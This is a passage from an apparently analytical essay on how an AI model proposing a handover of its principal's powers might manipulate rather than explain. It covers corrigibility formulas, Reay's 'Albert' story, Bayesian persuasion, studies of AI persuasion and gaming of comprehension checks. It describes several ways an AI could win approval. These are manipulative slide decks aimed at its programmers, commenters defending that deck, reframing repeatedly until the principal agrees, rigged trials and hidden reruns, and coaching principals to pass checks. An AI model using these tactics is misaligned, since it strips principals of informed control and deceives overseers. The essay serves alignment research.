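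A little evidence is enough to do this. In the example, her beliefs follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1. Suppose the noise in each new observation also has a variance of 1, and the observations average 2/3. After n of them, her estimate of the second option is (2 + 2n/3)/(n + 1). Three observations bring it down to 1, level with the first option. A fourth brings it down to 14/15, so she switches to the first option.

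Maria could be in this position. Suppose she somewhat overrates the assistant's ability to choose suppliers and greatly overrates her staff's, though her staff are better at it. The assistant shows her four bad choices that her staff made last year. The records are genuine, she reads them correctly, and she now has a more accurate view of her staff. She agrees to the handover because nobody has corrected her view of the assistant. She would also pass a teach-back, since she can correctly describe the proposal, the risks and the alternatives.

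Giving her evidence about both options would help. In the numerical example, a listener who receives the same number of observations of each option never switches, because the second option stays ahead. But equal evidence can still mislead a listener who holds one belief much more firmly than the other, at least until there is a lot of it. If her belief about the first option were as firm as one based on 100 observations, four observations of each option would leave her estimates at about 0.98 and 0.93, and she would still switch to the worse one.

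Another proposal was to choose facts by how useful the listener would expect them to be. That doesn't solve the problem, because the listener in the example would have been glad to get the evidence about the second option. As far as she knew, it could only help her choose. The explainer knew both true values and could see that the evidence would hurt her. The person who devised the example thought that doing this on purpose should count as manipulation. If the explainer had had no evidence about the first option, the same explanation would have been bad luck.

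### Leaving the listener's values alone

Perhaps we should protect the listener's values rather than their beliefs. Maria refused because of what she values, so it might be enough to require that the assistant leave her values as they would have been without it.

Max Harms, another alignment researcher, tried to express this mathematically in 2024 as part of a definition of corrigibility, which is roughly an AI's willingness to let its principal correct it. Harms started with the principal's power. A queen, Alice, has power over her diet if her servants bring her whatever food she orders. If they ignored her orders and worked out her favourite food from her body language, she would always get what she wanted, but Harms's formula would give her a power of zero because her choices would make no difference.

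An AI that tried only to increase its principal's power would have no objection to brainwashing. It might find that a principal with different values would be easier to empower, and change the values. Harms therefore multiplied the gain in power by a second term:

corrigibility = empowerment × similarity of values

Empowerment is how much more power the principal has than they would if the AI did nothing. The similarity term compares the values the principal is likely to have under the AI's policy with those they would have if the AI did nothing. It is 1 if the two sets of values are identical and approaches 0 as they have less in common. Suppose that one policy scores 10 for empowerment and leaves the principal's values as they were, so its total is 10 × 1 = 10. Another scores 15 but lowers the similarity to 0.5, so its total is 7.5, and the AI prefers the first.

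Harms offered this as a stopgap and acknowledged its faults. The formula penalises every change in values, even those people would welcome, so it discourages an AI from even talking about the history of philosophy. It could also lead the AI to undo changes caused by its earlier conversations. A reader noticed that it would stop the AI from protecting its principal against other manipulators. If a salesman would have changed Maria's values in the AI's absence, the AI stays closest to the baseline by letting him do so. Harms agreed, and suggested that comparing the AI with one that freezes for only a minute would reduce the problem.

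Steven Byrnes, who works on aligning brain-like AI, reviewed Harms's proposal and several others in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026). Byrnes thought Harms had understated how bad the stopgap penalty was, because even plain facts can change what a person wants. Harms replied that the penalty was meant to protect terminal values, which are what people want for its own sake, and not plans. The AI could tell Harms that a shop was closed, even though this would change Harms's plan to go there. But it shouldn't tell intense stories about the suffering of pigs and so change how much Harms cares about them. Byrnes conceded that the criticism might have been overstated, but still had no good idea of how to train a brain-like AI to respect such an abstract distinction.

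Harms's distinction fits Maria's case fairly well. The assistant could still correct her mistakes and answer her doubts about the forecast, but it couldn't try to change her wish for her staff to know the suppliers, for example by telling her moving stories about directors who learned to let go.

But people do not keep their values and plans separate. Maria may want her staff to know the plumbers partly because it gets boilers fixed faster, and partly because she thinks a charity should know the people who work in its homes. Figures on repair times bear only on the first reason. She might not know how much her refusal depends on each reason until she sees the figures. An assistant trying to get her approval could treat her whole objection as a matter of planning that better information could settle.

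Byrnes also considered comparing the listener with an idealised version of themselves. An AI would be giving counsel if it moved people towards what they would conclude after unlimited time to reflect in good conditions, and manipulating them if it moved them away from that conclusion. This test would not count the history of philosophy as manipulation. Byrnes thought the idea worth considering but doubted that such reflection has a well-defined result, and had no idea how to train an AI to aim for it. The more immediate problem in a handover is that nobody can ask the idealised Maria what she thinks, so the assistant would have to guess. If it expects her to agree after enough reflection, it is close to assuming that anyone who understood the proposal would accept it.

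### Albert's two slide decks

In some of the cases so far, the same explanation could look innocent or manipulative depending on why the explainer chose it. Douglas Reay's thought experiment *What should a friendly AI do, in this situation?* focuses on that choice. Albert is a young AI whose programmers let it improve itself slowly so that they can check each change. It wants to be friendly and open with them. While they are out, it learns that a Japanese financial company is letting another AI, Bertram, improve itself as fast as it can. Albert concludes that Bertram will soon overtake it, that this would be dangerous, and that the programmers should let Albert speed up.

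Albert makes a set of slides that present the facts as accurately and openly as possible, then predicts how the programmers will react. They have signed a contract that requires an oversight committee to approve any speeding up, and Albert expects them to follow the procedure and hope for the best. So it drafts a second deck that uses phrases that will remind them of horror films they have seen and exploits gaps in their understanding of exponential growth. Albert predicts that this deck will work.

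The programmers in the first prediction may fully understand the danger and still think that a committee should decide. Albert expects them to refuse and infers that they are about to act against their own interests, much as an explainer with a stake in the outcome might infer that Maria is confused.

The second deck is manipulative on almost any account. Claudia Mills, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, wrote that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason can work as well as a good one. Albert treats the horror films this way. But suppose Albert drafted a third deck, which properly explained exponential growth and predictably frightened the programmers into agreeing. That deck would correct a mistake that bears on the decision, so its content would be hard to object to. We might still worry that Albert had included the correction only because it would persuade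 them.

Several people who discussed Reay's story thought that Albert should show the manipulative deck, or could see a case for it. One compared Albert to a teenager who misleads his father to take an excellent job, and approved of both. Reay suggested that the programmers might choose to be deceived in this instance if they were wiser and braver. Others replied that Albert listens to its programmers because it might be wrong, and that this reason matters most when it disagrees with them. One argued that an AI should commit to never manipulating its programmers, because being willing to manipulate them makes it less trustworthy in every situation, including the many where it has no good excuse.

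One of the readers who wanted to intervene earlier proposed that Albert's systems suspend it as soon as they detect it working out how to manipulate the programmers. Another asked how anyone would recognise when that had begun. An AI that wants to learn about its programmers' values also has to predict how they will react to its questions. Explaining raises the same difficulty, because Albert can't make a clear slide without some idea of what will confuse the people reading it.

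An AI might also fail to notice that it had gone from explaining to persuading. Byrnes observes that people tend to call influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't. Those who become good at changing what others want usually use that skill, and describe themselves as inspiring or charismatic. Albert could sincerely describe the second deck as urgent advice.

### Wanting to be understood and wanting a yes

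Albert's story suggests the simple rule that an explainer should have no view about what the listener decides. The AI would supply relevant information and leave the rest to the person. Counsellors have a similar ideal of neutrality. Byrnes thinks this approach has many strengths and fits our intuitions about manipulation, but rejects it.

Byrnes objects that an explainer who doesn't care what we end up believing will explain badly. In Byrnes's view, the most important use of advanced AI is to discover true and important things, including things about the dangers of AI, and to make people understand them. An indifferent AI would produce plausible nonsense, or correct explanations that we couldn't understand. Byrnes would prefer something like a "disagreeable nerd", who notices where we are confused and keeps looking for a clearer way to correct us. But such an AI works hard to give us particular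 beliefs, and because our beliefs affect what we want, it also indirectly influences our desires.

One commenter proposed that the AI try to make people fully understand its evidence and arguments without trying to affect their conclusion. If some prejudice led them to dismiss an argument they had understood, the AI would leave the prejudice alone. Another commenter suggested letting the AI influence people's beliefs only when they had asked it about the question, or when it did so openly and without much pressure. For example, it could write a note explaining why it thought a policy was a mistake, but it couldn't reframe the whole discussion to get a different policy.

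Someone who believes a conspiracy theory is a more worrying case than the disagreeable nerd. As another commenter noted, they also want to clear up our confusion, and are just as sincere and persistent. Neither person can easily tell which of the two they are. An assistant that overestimates its skill with suppliers would be in the same position if it tried to make Maria "understand" that it would choose better than her staff.

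Byrnes suspects that no precise definition of manipulation will hold up under pressure from a powerful AI. Others are less worried, because people could make the judgement themselves. A principal could tell the AI not to do anything the principal would consider manipulative, and to report borderline cases. The reply was that an AI with some other goal could learn to influence people in ways they would not object to at the time, or steer them away from asking the question that would expose it. This worry is serious for a system much cleverer than its principal, but less so for an office assistant whose explanations Maria can save and show to a colleague.

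A handover also requires less of an explainer than convincing people of surprising truths, which is what Byrnes wants an AI to do. Maria can know everything on her assistant's answer key and still refuse, so the assistant can care a great deal whether she understands its forecast without caring whether she believes it.

The assistant will often know how a correction is likely to affect Maria's answer. If she has missed the £5,000 limit, telling her about it makes her more likely to say yes, but the assistant should tell her anyway. The prediction is harmless as long as it doesn't determine what the assistant says. One way to test this is to imagine that the assistant would benefit if she said no. It should still correct the same mistakes, in the same order and with the same emphasis. An assistant that corrects Maria when she overestimates the risks but keeps quiet when she overestimates the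 savings fails this test, even if it has never told her anything false.

Explaining and persuading are easy to distinguish in theory, but much harder to tell apart by watching an assistant. Suppose two versions of an explanation each leave 85 out of 100 principals able to restate the proposal correctly, but 50 agree after hearing the first version and 60 after hearing the second. An assistant that cared only about understanding would have no reason to prefer either version. If it cared even slightly about getting agreement, it would always use the second, and its comprehension scores would be the same.

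## Reworking the explanation until the principal says yes

An assistant that prefers whichever explanation gets more people to agree doesn't have to say anything false. It can keep explaining until the principal agrees, or choose in advance what evidence she will see. Simple arithmetic shows how much each method could sway a principal who understands everything she hears. Experiments on AI-written explanations give some idea of how much such explanations sway people in practice.

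### Asking ten times

In teach-back, the explainer stops when the patient restates the proposal correctly. Suppose Maria's assistant instead stops when she agrees. Her settled answer is no, but people aren't perfectly consistent, and she has a 15 per cent chance of saying yes each time the assistant reframes the plan. It tells her only true things. One day it describes the plan as saving her four hours a week, and another day it compares her charity with others that have stopped approving small payments by hand.

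If the rounds are independent, the chance that Maria is still refusing after *n* of them is 0.85ⁿ. After ten rounds this is about 0.20, so the chance that she has said yes is about 80 per cent. Five rounds are enough to make a yes more likely than not.

Most of this comes from the stopping rule. A refusal leads to another round and an acceptance ends the process, so Maria keeps her powers only if she refuses all ten versions. If the assistant instead showed her all ten and went by the majority of her answers, she would hand over her powers about once in 700 times, even though she would be just as easy to sway in any one round.

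The rounds probably wouldn't be independent, because the assistant can learn something about what Maria cares about from each refusal and adapt. If she mentions her staff, the next version can start with the hours they would save. Suppose that this raises the chance of a yes by three percentage points each round, from 15 per cent in the first to 42 per cent in the tenth. Maria would then say yes within ten rounds 97 per cent of the time.

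A tired principal may stop reading, so that new framings have no effect on her, or she may agree just to end the conversation. OpenAI warns that users start approving frequent requests out of habit, which suggests that the second is a real danger.

Maria might also become more resistant as she notices that the assistant keeps trying. If her chance of saying yes fell by a fifth each round, the assistant would get a yes within ten rounds only half the time. Its overall chance of getting one would never rise above about 54 per cent, however long it kept going.

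Finally, principals differ. An average of 15 per cent could mean that half of them have a 30 per cent chance of agreeing in each round and the other half will never agree. After ten rounds, nearly all of the first half would have agreed, and none of the second.

| Chance of a yes in each round | After 1 round | After 3 | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 15% | 15% | 39% | 56% | 80% |
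| Rises by 3 points each round | 15% | 45% | 69% | 97% |
| Falls by a fifth each round | 15% | 32% | 41% | 50% |
| 30% for half of principals, 0% for the rest | 15% | 33% | 42% | 49% |

These rates are all invented, and the real rates could be much lower for someone with a firm objection. But in each row, persistence at least triples the number of acceptances.

There is a little evidence about hardening. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people 40 AI answers each, all with explanations. 30 of the answers were wrong. Average trust on a seven-point scale slipped from 4.9 at the start to 4.5 near the end. It was about 4.1 after one answer that a participant had distrusted, but just above 2 after ten in a row. The researchers take this as a sign that catching bad explanations reduces trust. However, they counted any rating of 3 or below as a catch, so the long runs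 probably come from people who distrusted the AI throughout. The slow overall decline is better evidence, and it suggests that people harden only slightly.

An assistant could also avoid fatigue and hardening by testing its framings in private. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues built a system that does this for political arguments, described in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). At each turn, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and a second model picked the one it predicted would change the listener's opinion most. The listener saw only that reply and had no way of knowing about the others. Choosing replies this way moved opinions a further 2.3 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot was an openly available model. With the big developers' own models, the average gain was only 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice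 to matter much.

### Choosing the test

Repetition works because Maria is inconsistent. But an assistant can also get more acceptances from a perfectly consistent principal who draws the right conclusion from everything she hears. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how this can happen with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The law requires the prosecutor to report the full outcome of the investigation, but the prosecutor decides what to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run.

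Suppose Maria has no objection in principle to the handover and only wants to know whether it would suit the charity. She and the assistant both think there is a 30 per cent chance that it would. She will accept if she comes to think the chance is at least 50 per cent, so she will refuse if she learns nothing more. If she could find out for certain, she would accept 30 per cent of the time.

The assistant offers to run a one-month trial in which it picks suppliers for some repairs. It chooses the repairs and decides what counts as a pass, and it promises to report the result whatever happens. It designs the trial to pass every time if the handover would suit Maria, and three times in seven if it wouldn't. For example, it might choose simple repairs that even someone mediocre at picking plumbers would usually get right. It recommends the handover if the trial passes and advises against it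 otherwise.

In 100 such cases, the results would be:

| | Assistant recommends it | Assistant advises against it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handover suits Maria | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Handover doesn't suit her | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Half of the 60 recommendations are right, so a recommendation raises the probability to exactly 0.5 and Maria accepts. The assistant gets a yes 60 per cent of the time instead of 30.

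The figure of three in seven comes from Bayes's rule. If a handover that doesn't suit Maria passes with probability *q*, then after a pass the probability that it suits her is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*q*).

This is at least 0.5 as long as *q* is at most 3/7. Maria would ignore the recommendation if the trial were more lenient than that, and a stricter trial would lose the assistant acceptances it could have had.

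Maria isn't making a mistake. She knows how the assistant designed the trial and that it did so to get as many acceptances as possible. The method works because the assistant loses nothing when a trial fails. A failed trial makes Maria certain that the handover is wrong for her, but she was going to refuse anyway. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a persuader can gain this way whenever the listener would otherwise choose something else and a small change in her beliefs wouldn't change her choice.

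The trial makes Maria right no more often than if she refused every time. Always refusing would make her right in 70 cases out of 100. With the trial, she correctly accepts in 30 cases and correctly refuses in 40, which is also 70. A trial that always gave the right answer would make her right in all 100.

She would also pass any reasonable comprehension check. She can describe the powers she is giving up, the alternatives, how the trial works and how often it wrongly passes a handover. She can even say that the recommendation has only a 50% chance of being right. But the assistant chose the trial, which is weak, and her understanding of it doesn't make it a better test.

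Maria would be better protected if she were harder to convince. When a listener starts out below her threshold, the assistant's highest possible chance of getting a yes is her starting belief divided by her threshold, here 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If Maria wanted to be 75 per cent sure, the assistant could get a yes at most 40 per cent of the time. If she wanted to be 90 per cent sure, the maximum would fall to 33 per cent, close to the 30 per cent she would give if she knew the truth.

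Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the persuader can't distort or conceal the result once it is known. An assistant that could hide results would find it easier to persuade Maria. Suppose the assistant uses a stricter trial that passes only 10 per cent of the handovers that don't suit her, but runs the trial up to five times and tells her only about the first pass. The chance that an unsuitable handover passes at least once is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent, which is almost three in seven. If Maria knew about the reruns, a pass would lead her to put the probability that the handover suits her at 51 per cent, and she would still accept. If she thought there had been only one trial, she would put it at 81 per cent.

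The calculation depends on Maria being unsure about a fact. In the original story, she refuses because she wants her staff to know the suppliers, and no trial of the assistant's prices is relevant to that. Choosing the evidence can therefore persuade a principal who doubts the forecast but is of little use when the disagreement is about values, while repetition could work in both cases.

### Persuasion without instructions

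Ordinary chatbots already use persuasive techniques when nobody has asked them to. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) studied this by turning 40 popular Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and general curiosity into questions. The researchers simulated 6,000 conversations between five AI models and users with 15 styles of reply, such as arguing, venting and asking for facts. They told the model to be as persuasive as possible in half of the conversations and gave it only minimal instructions in the rest. One of the five models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled all the replies using a list of 40 persuasive techniques.

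The models were not instructed to persuade, but 7,654 of their 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasion technique. Logical appeals appeared in 69 per cent of replies and framing in 34 per cent. By comparison, 63 per cent of 372 popular human comments on the same Reddit posts contained a technique. The density of techniques in the models' replies hardly varied with how the user responded, even when the user argued with them.

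This is less alarming than it sounds. The list counts giving reasons as a persuasive technique, and it is hard to answer a question properly without giving any. Longer replies also have more room for at least one technique. Poungpeth and colleagues point out that finding a technique in a message doesn't show that the message persuades anyone, and the study had no real users whose minds could change.

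In the other half of the conversations, where the researchers told the models to persuade, framing rose by 18 percentage points, and encouraging the user to reflect fell from about 21 per cent of replies to under 4 per cent. A model with an incentive to get agreement might therefore keep giving reasons, much as it otherwise would, but stop inviting the user to think the matter over.

The audit's setting is quite different from a handover. The simulated users wanted advice about their own lives or an explanation of something, and the models gained nothing from any particular answer. The audit shows what an assistant's explanations might contain by default, but not how many principals would agree because of them.

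### Explanations for wrong answers

Other researchers have measured how explanations affect people's beliefs, usually by having an AI defend something false. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI said whether the headline was true or false, and the participant could revise the rating. For some participants, the AI also explained its verdict. About half of the verdicts were wrong.

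Most of the harm came from the wrong verdict itself, but adding an explanation made it considerably worse. For false headlines, a wrong verdict alone raised belief by 0.71 points, and an explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict alone lowered belief by 1.72 points, and an explanation lowered it by another 0.72.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This may not mean that lies are more convincing. The researchers measured how far each rating moved, and someone who already thinks a headline is false can't move far when an honest AI agrees. The comparison also wasn't part of their preregistered analysis.

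People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were no better protected. Those who said they knew a lot about a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. But explanations that didn't support their conclusion were less successful at making people believe false headlines, by 0.35 points. If the assistant told Maria that the charity had overpaid one plumber and that the assistant should therefore choose every supplier, she might well notice that the conclusion doesn't follow.

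*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, also included trivia questions. One published example labels the statement that a plane's black box is black as true, and an explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange, so at least one trivia label seems to be wrong. The headline results don't depend on it.

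GPT-3 wrote all of these explanations, and current models write far better ones. The participants judged whether a claim was true, and had nothing to gain or lose. A handover proposal contains some factual claims, such as what the charity paid its plumbers last year, but Maria also has to decide what she wants.

Fan and colleagues used a newer model and a wider range of topics. Their 40 questions came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in fields from medicine to law. For each question, participants saw the AI's answer with a short explanation, rated how much they trusted it, and said what their trust was based on. In about 65 per cent of cases, they named the explanation. In those cases, the average trust rating was 4.53 out of 7 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, which was not a statistically significant difference.

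Participants who relied on their own knowledge were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rating their trust in wrong answers at 4.47 and in right ones at 5.76. The first result looks worse than it is, because people who spotted an error would often have said that they used their own knowledge, leaving those who missed it in the group that relied on the explanation. Across all the tasks, participants were not completely fooled and trusted right answers about 0.37 points more than wrong ones.

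On easy questions, participants rated their trust in wrong answers at 3.69 and in right ones at 4.98, but on hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. They also trusted wrong answers more in business and management, by 5.07 to 4.56. In mathematics and law, they trusted wrong answers much less than right ones.

The explanations that best preserved trust in wrong answers looked like expert advice, with a neutral tone and citations or statistics. Flattery and displays of sympathy generally did worse. This is a problem for Maria because she would probably find a sober explanation with figures the most reassuring. Her proposal also concerns a business question that she can't easily check.

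But trusting an answer on a screen is different from handing over a power. The participants didn't have to act on their ratings, and every question had a correct answer. The researchers also discarded the explanations that an AI judge rated least trustworthy, so the study tested only the higher-rated ones.

### Explanations in good faith

A sincere assistant would explain a recommendation it believed was right. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this kind of explanation on 320 people. Each participant made 20 predictions about real people in a dataset, either whether an adult earned above a certain income or whether a student passed a course. Participants saw the person's details and a prediction by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. A quarter of them got no explanation, and the others got one that was neutral,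 mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive.

Accuracy was about the same in all four groups, and so was how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. The researchers had expected more persuasive explanations to make people less accurate.

The explanations did change how often people followed the AI's predictions. Those who read a neutral explanation followed them significantly more often than those who saw only the prediction. Mild persuasion produced a similar but less certain increase. The effect weakened with extreme persuasion, perhaps because the exaggerated language put people off. Participants in that group also took much longer to decide.

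Following the AI more often didn't make people more accurate, even though the AI was fairly accurate. A further analysis suggests this was because much of the extra agreement came when the AI was wrong. People who saw only the AI's prediction were better at telling good predictions from bad ones. This analysis was exploratory, and each group had only 80 people, so it needs repeating.

If the result holds up, an assistant could make Maria more likely to agree by giving her a plain explanation that it believes, without improving her decision. But the task differs from a handover. Participants saw each explanation once and couldn't ask questions. After every prediction they learned whether they had been right, so they could adjust how far they relied on the AI. Maria has to decide before she gets any such feedback, and she knows things about her staff and her charity that the assistant doesn't.

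### Nine minutes of conversation

An assistant that proposes a handover would probably discuss it with the principal, which gives it more chances to persuade than a single message would. In three experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. They instructed the model to persuade the person of a particular position. They measured agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and compared the results with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

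Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. They moved opinions 41 per cent further than a 200-word message when GPT-4o did the persuading, and 52 per cent further when GPT-4.5 did. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Tailoring arguments to each person made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave the models each person's opinions and reasons, and in some cases their age, gender and politics. This added 0.43 points on average, and none of the methods added more than one point. An assistant that knows Maria well may therefore have only a small advantage. But a stranger's demographics reveal much less than months of working with someone, so the result doesn't rule out a larger effect for a personal assistant.

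Two psychological tactics, appealing to the listener's moral values and "deep canvassing" (drawing out the listener's own experiences), worked less well than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Telling it to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simple instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

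A comprehension check could easily reward the same approach, since an assistant that supplies more facts seems to be explaining more thoroughly. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. It isn't clear how persuasive the models would have been if limited to true claims, as an honest assistant would be.

The average shift was also modest. Ten points on a scale of agreement may not turn a no into a yes, especially a firm no. And the participants were giving opinions on public issues, with no practical consequences, whereas Maria is deciding who will spend her charity's money.

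### From opinions to choices

People's opinions and actions can change independently. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports 2026 experiments that measured both. Conversations with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition, on topics such as nuclear disarmament, by more than ten percentage points. But the conditions that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures, and the two effects were uncorrelated. The opinion trials may therefore overestimate or underestimate how many people would agree to a handover.

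*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes a contest between AI and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. The AI was better at changing attitudes and at getting people to give real money to charity. Signing a petition or donating is a real act, but a brief one, whereas a handover gives the assistant a power it can keep using.

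The experiment closest to Maria's situation involves an AI with a stake in what people choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers each choose a book to receive from a real catalogue. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that moved sponsored books up the results. Others talked to a chatbot, which in some groups the researchers had instructed to steer them towards the sponsored books.

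| How participants chose | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

A fifth of the books were sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored one 20 per cent of the time. Putting sponsored books first made little difference, so order mattered much less here than what the chatbot said about each book. Telling people about the sponsorship lowered the rate at which they picked sponsored books by less than six percentage points, which could have been chance. Asking the chatbot to hide its intentions made it harder to catch but also considerably less persuasive.

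Participants then chose between keeping their book and taking a dollar. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. After Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had faced a persuasive chatbot. Most of those who had wanted their book still wanted it. Perhaps the chatbot had helped them find something they liked, or they had come to believe its description. A principal's satisfaction with a handover would be similarly hard to interpret.

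A free e-book is a much smaller matter than control over a charity's payments, and the readers mostly had no reason to refuse a sponsored one, whereas Maria has already given her reason for refusing. But the readers could look at the books themselves, while much of what Maria knows about how well the assistant would choose suppliers comes from the assistant.

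## When passing the check becomes the goal

The trustees of Maria's charity did not hear the assistant explain the handover. To find out whether she understood it, they will probably look for a recorded pass, as a hospital manager would look for a note of the teach-back in the medical record. A developer reviewing thousands of these conversations would count the passes. Once people judge an explainer by that count, the explainer has a reason to raise it, by teaching or by other means.

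Suppose 60 out of 100 principals understand a proposal. A good check passes 57 of those 60 and 4 of the 40 who don't understand, so 61 people pass and 93 per cent of them understand. Then the assistant starts coaching principals to pass the check, and 32 of the 40 pass without understanding any more than before. The pass rate rises from 61 to 89 per cent, but now only 64 per cent of the people who pass understand the proposal. Anyone who sees only the pass rate will think the explanations have improved.

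An assistant that wants Maria to pass the check may not care whether she accepts or refuses the handover, as long as she can describe it. But a proper check stops any handover the principal hasn't understood, so an assistant that wants Maria's powers needs her both to pass and to accept. Coaching does the most harm to principals who already want to accept, because the check may be the only thing stopping the handover.

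Medical researchers face a similar pressure because they need participants. Some worry that confirming people's comprehension will slow enrolment, according to Relias Media's *IC requirements may be met, but do subjects comprehend what they sign*. Paasche-Orlow, a researcher interviewed for the piece, has found that spending much more time on consent does not slow enrolment.

### Questions that are easy to pass

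Maria's assistant could raise its pass rate in at least five ways without teaching her anything.

| Shortcut | What the assistant might ask | A better question |
|---|---|---|
| Easier questions | "What is the payment limit?" | "A plumber splits a £6,000 job into two bills of £3,000. What would I do?" |
| Leading questions | "You'd still control the large payments, wouldn't you?" | "Which payments would you no longer see before they go out?" |
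| Supplying the phrases | "This saves you time and keeps you in control. Can you say that back to me?" | "How would you tell your staff what is going to change for them?" |
| Retesting on the same items | "Let's try that one again. Would I ask you before paying a £4,000 bill?" | "You come back from a week's holiday. What could I have paid while you were away?" |
| Dropping consequences from the key | "What would you gain from the handover?" | "What might your staff lose if I chose the suppliers?" |

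The question about the limit is fair, but Maria could answer it without realising what the limit allows. For example, the assistant would pay both of the plumber's bills without asking her, since each is under £5,000. She can work this out from the terms, but only if she thinks about how they would apply.

People can do well on questions of fact and badly on questions that require an inference. *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research* compared two ways of explaining a study, then gave participants eleven factual questions and one inferential question. In both groups, participants got about 90 per cent of the factual questions right, but only about 35 per cent of participants answered the inferential question correctly. If the researchers had left that question out, almost everyone would have looked well informed. A single question is weak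 evidence, because it may have been confusing or unusually hard, but the result shows how much a pass rate can depend on which questions the examiner picks.

A leading question contains its own answer, so Maria can pass the check just by agreeing. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's teach-back guide for researchers, *Informed Consent*, avoids this with open-ended questions such as "What good things might happen?" and "What bad things might happen?" Someone who hasn't followed the explanation will have trouble answering either.

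Supplying the phrases is harder to spot, because a transcript will show Maria giving full and accurate answers. The assistant could use the same sentence three times in its explanation and then ask her to describe the plan, and she might simply repeat that sentence. Some repetition is unavoidable, since someone learning about a new arrangement needs words for it. Asking Maria what she would tell her staff helps because the assistant's stock phrase doesn't answer that question.

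### Repeating the check until people pass

Going over a mistake and asking again is an essential part of teach-back. But repeating the same question is a problem, because Maria may have learned only the answer.

A principal might pass a multiple-choice test without learning the answers. Suppose she guesses on seven yes-or-no questions, and the assistant tells her which ones she got wrong. She can change those answers and pass on the second attempt. If each question has three options, she can rule out her wrong guesses and is certain to pass by the third attempt. If the assistant asked seven new three-option questions each time, her chance of guessing them all would stay at 1 in 2,187.

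The best-known study of repeated checking is Sudore and colleagues' *Use of a modified informed consent process among vulnerable patients* (2006). The researchers were recruiting 204 people aged 50 or over for a trial of advance directive forms, on which people record their wishes about future medical care. Their average age was 61, and 40 per cent had limited literacy. Each person listened to the consent form, which was written at the reading level of an American 11- or 12-year-old, and then answered seven questions. The researchers explained again whatever the person had got wrong, and repeated the questions and teaching until the person got everything right.

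*"Teach-to-Goal" to Better Assess Informed Consent Comprehension among Incarcerated Clinical Research Participants* (Ahalt, Sudore and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar procedure with 129 older people in jail. The procedure used nine questions and allowed three attempts.

| Share who had answered everything correctly | After one attempt | After two | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudore and colleagues | 28% | 80% | 98% of those who engaged |
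| Ahalt and colleagues | 46% | 90% | 97% |

Signatures would have been a poor guide to understanding in both studies, because most people in each group got at least one question wrong after hearing a simple form read aloud. In the 2006 study, about 72 per cent of those who failed the first round passed the second. People with lower literacy and Black participants needed more rounds, but nearly everyone who kept going eventually passed.

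The final figure of 98 per cent is less informative, because the researchers repeated the process until people passed and counted only those who engaged with it. An assistant could similarly improve its own figures by leaving out principals who gave up halfway.

The rise also does not show how much of the improvement was understanding. Some people may have grasped the trial on the second hearing, while others may have remembered the correction to a particular question. The two sometimes overlap. If the assistant tells Maria that the limit is £5,000 and she repeats it a minute later, she has learned the limit, but she may not be able to apply it to two bills of £3,000.

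A larger American study did change the questions. *Exploring Understanding of "Understanding"* (Beskow and Weinfurt, 2019) discusses a national online survey about joining a biobank, which stores people's samples and health information for research. People who got a question wrong reviewed the relevant part of the consent form and then answered a different question on the same topic. About a third still hadn't shown that they understood all the essential points.

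This result is much worse than the one in the 2006 study, and the new questions may be part of the reason. But the people in the survey also had nobody to explain things to them, and just went back to the same form. An experiment could separate the two explanations by teaching everyone the same way, then giving half of them the old questions and the other half new ones. If both halves did equally well, repetition would be doing more than helping people remember answers.

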